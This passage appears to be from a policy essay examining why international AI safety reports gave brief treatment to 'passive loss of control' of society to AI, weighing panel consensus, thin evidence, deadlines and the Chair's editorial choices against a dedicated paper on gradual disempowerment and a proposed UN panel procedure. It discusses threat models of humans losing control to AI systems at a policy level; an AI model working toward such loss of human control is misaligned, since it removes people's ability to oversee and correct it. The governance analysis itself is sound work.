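We shouldn't attribute the threshold to consensus alone, because any report that discusses how likely an outcome is has to define that outcome. The earlier works contain thresholds too. The production web, for example, becomes irreversible once people depend on it for too many basic needs. The 2025 paragraph on passive loss still describes a process. The reports could have kept the threshold and added a measure of progress towards it, such as the share of an office's decisions that staff can still make unaided.

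### A name that officials can use

Before January 2025, an official who wanted to raise the subject with a minister could choose between the terms "going out with a whimper", "enfeeblement" and "the production web". The 2025 report's term, "passive loss of control", is less vivid but far more useful in a briefing. It also has the standing of an international report, which ministers from France and the United Kingdom call "a global reference point" in their foreword. The official can cite the report without first having to convince anyone that one researcher's essay is worth reading.

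That standing is limited, because a minister can welcome the report without having noticed one paragraph around page 101. The forewords suggest that ministers had other things in mind. In the interim report, South Korea's minister Lee Jong-Ho mentions the possibility of "autonomous systems exceeding human control", which is closer to active loss of control.

Naming a subject makes it easier to find, but also easier to leave out in a single sentence. Later writers took up the name, but the 2026 safety report and the review of evidence on agentic AI use it mainly to identify what they will not discuss.

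### Thin evidence, short deadlines and editorial choice

A cautious writer with no panel to satisfy might also have kept passive loss of control short, because the evidence was thin. Nobody had observed a society losing control in this way, and the works on it rely mostly on reasoning from incentives and analogies. But the 2025 report gave more space to another subject with limited evidence. Its paragraph on people who deliberately give up control to AI has only one citation but is about 160 words long, which is longer than the paragraph on passive loss.

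The report also tells policymakers to take active loss of control seriously, even though the evidence is thin. It says that if the risk is substantial, addressing it will take a lot of work in advance, and waiting for clear evidence might leave too little time. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office where training a caseworker takes years and the people who could teach her are about to retire.

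In his closing note to the 2024 interim report, Bengio explains that the short schedule left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". The experts had about six months from the Bletchley summit, and they took comments from only a few civil society organisations and none from companies. These limits could easily explain why the paragraph on delegation is only five sentences long.

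A shortage of time is a weaker explanation for the full report. The writers could continue until 5 December 2024, and 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies reviewed the text. The treatment of delegation became clearer but hardly longer. In his earlier note, Bengio gave the global AI divide and the environment as examples of topics the next edition should cover in more detail, but he did not include slow loss of control.

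Editorial choice is the hardest explanation to separate from consensus. As Chair, Bengio had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording, so he could have settled on three categories of risk, and on the most discussed scenarios, without any pressure from the panel. But he also credits the panel with shaping the scope at the start, and he may have avoided choices he expected its members to object to. In that case, the search for consensus would have influenced the text even if no panel member complained.

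The drafts and the panel's comments would help to show how much the consensus format affected the coverage of slow-failure ideas. If an early draft had two pages on delegation and panel members called them speculative, the format probably caused the cut. If the first draft already had only one paragraph, the reason was the writers' own choices or the available literature. Judging by the published text, the state of research probably explains most of the brevity, and the division into chapters looks like an editorial choice. The pressure to agree more plausibly explains the threshold, because experts who disagree about how far a process has gone can still agree that it isn't complete.

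### The same subject without a panel

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, came out in January 2025, the same month as the full report. The report's writers had already finished, so they could not have drawn on the published paper. Its six authors did not need the agreement of a panel of national experts, and they could devote the whole paper to the gradual loss of human influence. The Singapore Consensus later cited it for changes across the economy, culture and government, which a reader of the safety reports would have to collect from separate chapters. This suggests that researchers in late 2024 knew enough to describe the problem in one place. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a panel, because explaining one danger is much easier than covering everything from fake content to copyright, as the report had to. A paper by six people who share a concern also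 gives a government less reason to think that sceptics would accept its argument.

### The case for consensus

Sceptics can improve an idea by scrutinising it. Slow-failure arguments have many steps, and someone who already believes the conclusion may miss a weak one. A sceptical reviewer of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would probably have asked, rightly, for better evidence of enfeeblement than a comparison with a film. If she then accepted a shorter passage, a minister who shares her doubts would have some reason to take it seriously.

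The interim report's conclusion goes further and argues that uncertainty creates "an urgent need to broker consensus", since progress may be rapid and the consequences large. This is more convincing for decisions that countries have to make together, such as common tests for dangerous models, than for those a city can make without the agreement of 30 countries, such as keeping a few trained caseworkers.

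Other procedures could give a panel more power than it had over these reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a UN body on AI whose advisory council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority. The proposal justifies this as a way to win political support, and acknowledges that the IPCC may work differently.

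If the council were the size of the 2025 panel, 22 of its 33 members could add or delete a paragraph. Governments might use that power to protect themselves, because they are among those who hand decisions to AI. Few would want the report to say that they had stopped checking their own benefits systems. But 22 countries that worried about depending on foreign AI could also insert a chapter on slow loss of control that the scientists had left out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would also keep notes of dissenting opinions, so countries that lost a vote could record their objections, as Seoighe did in 2024.
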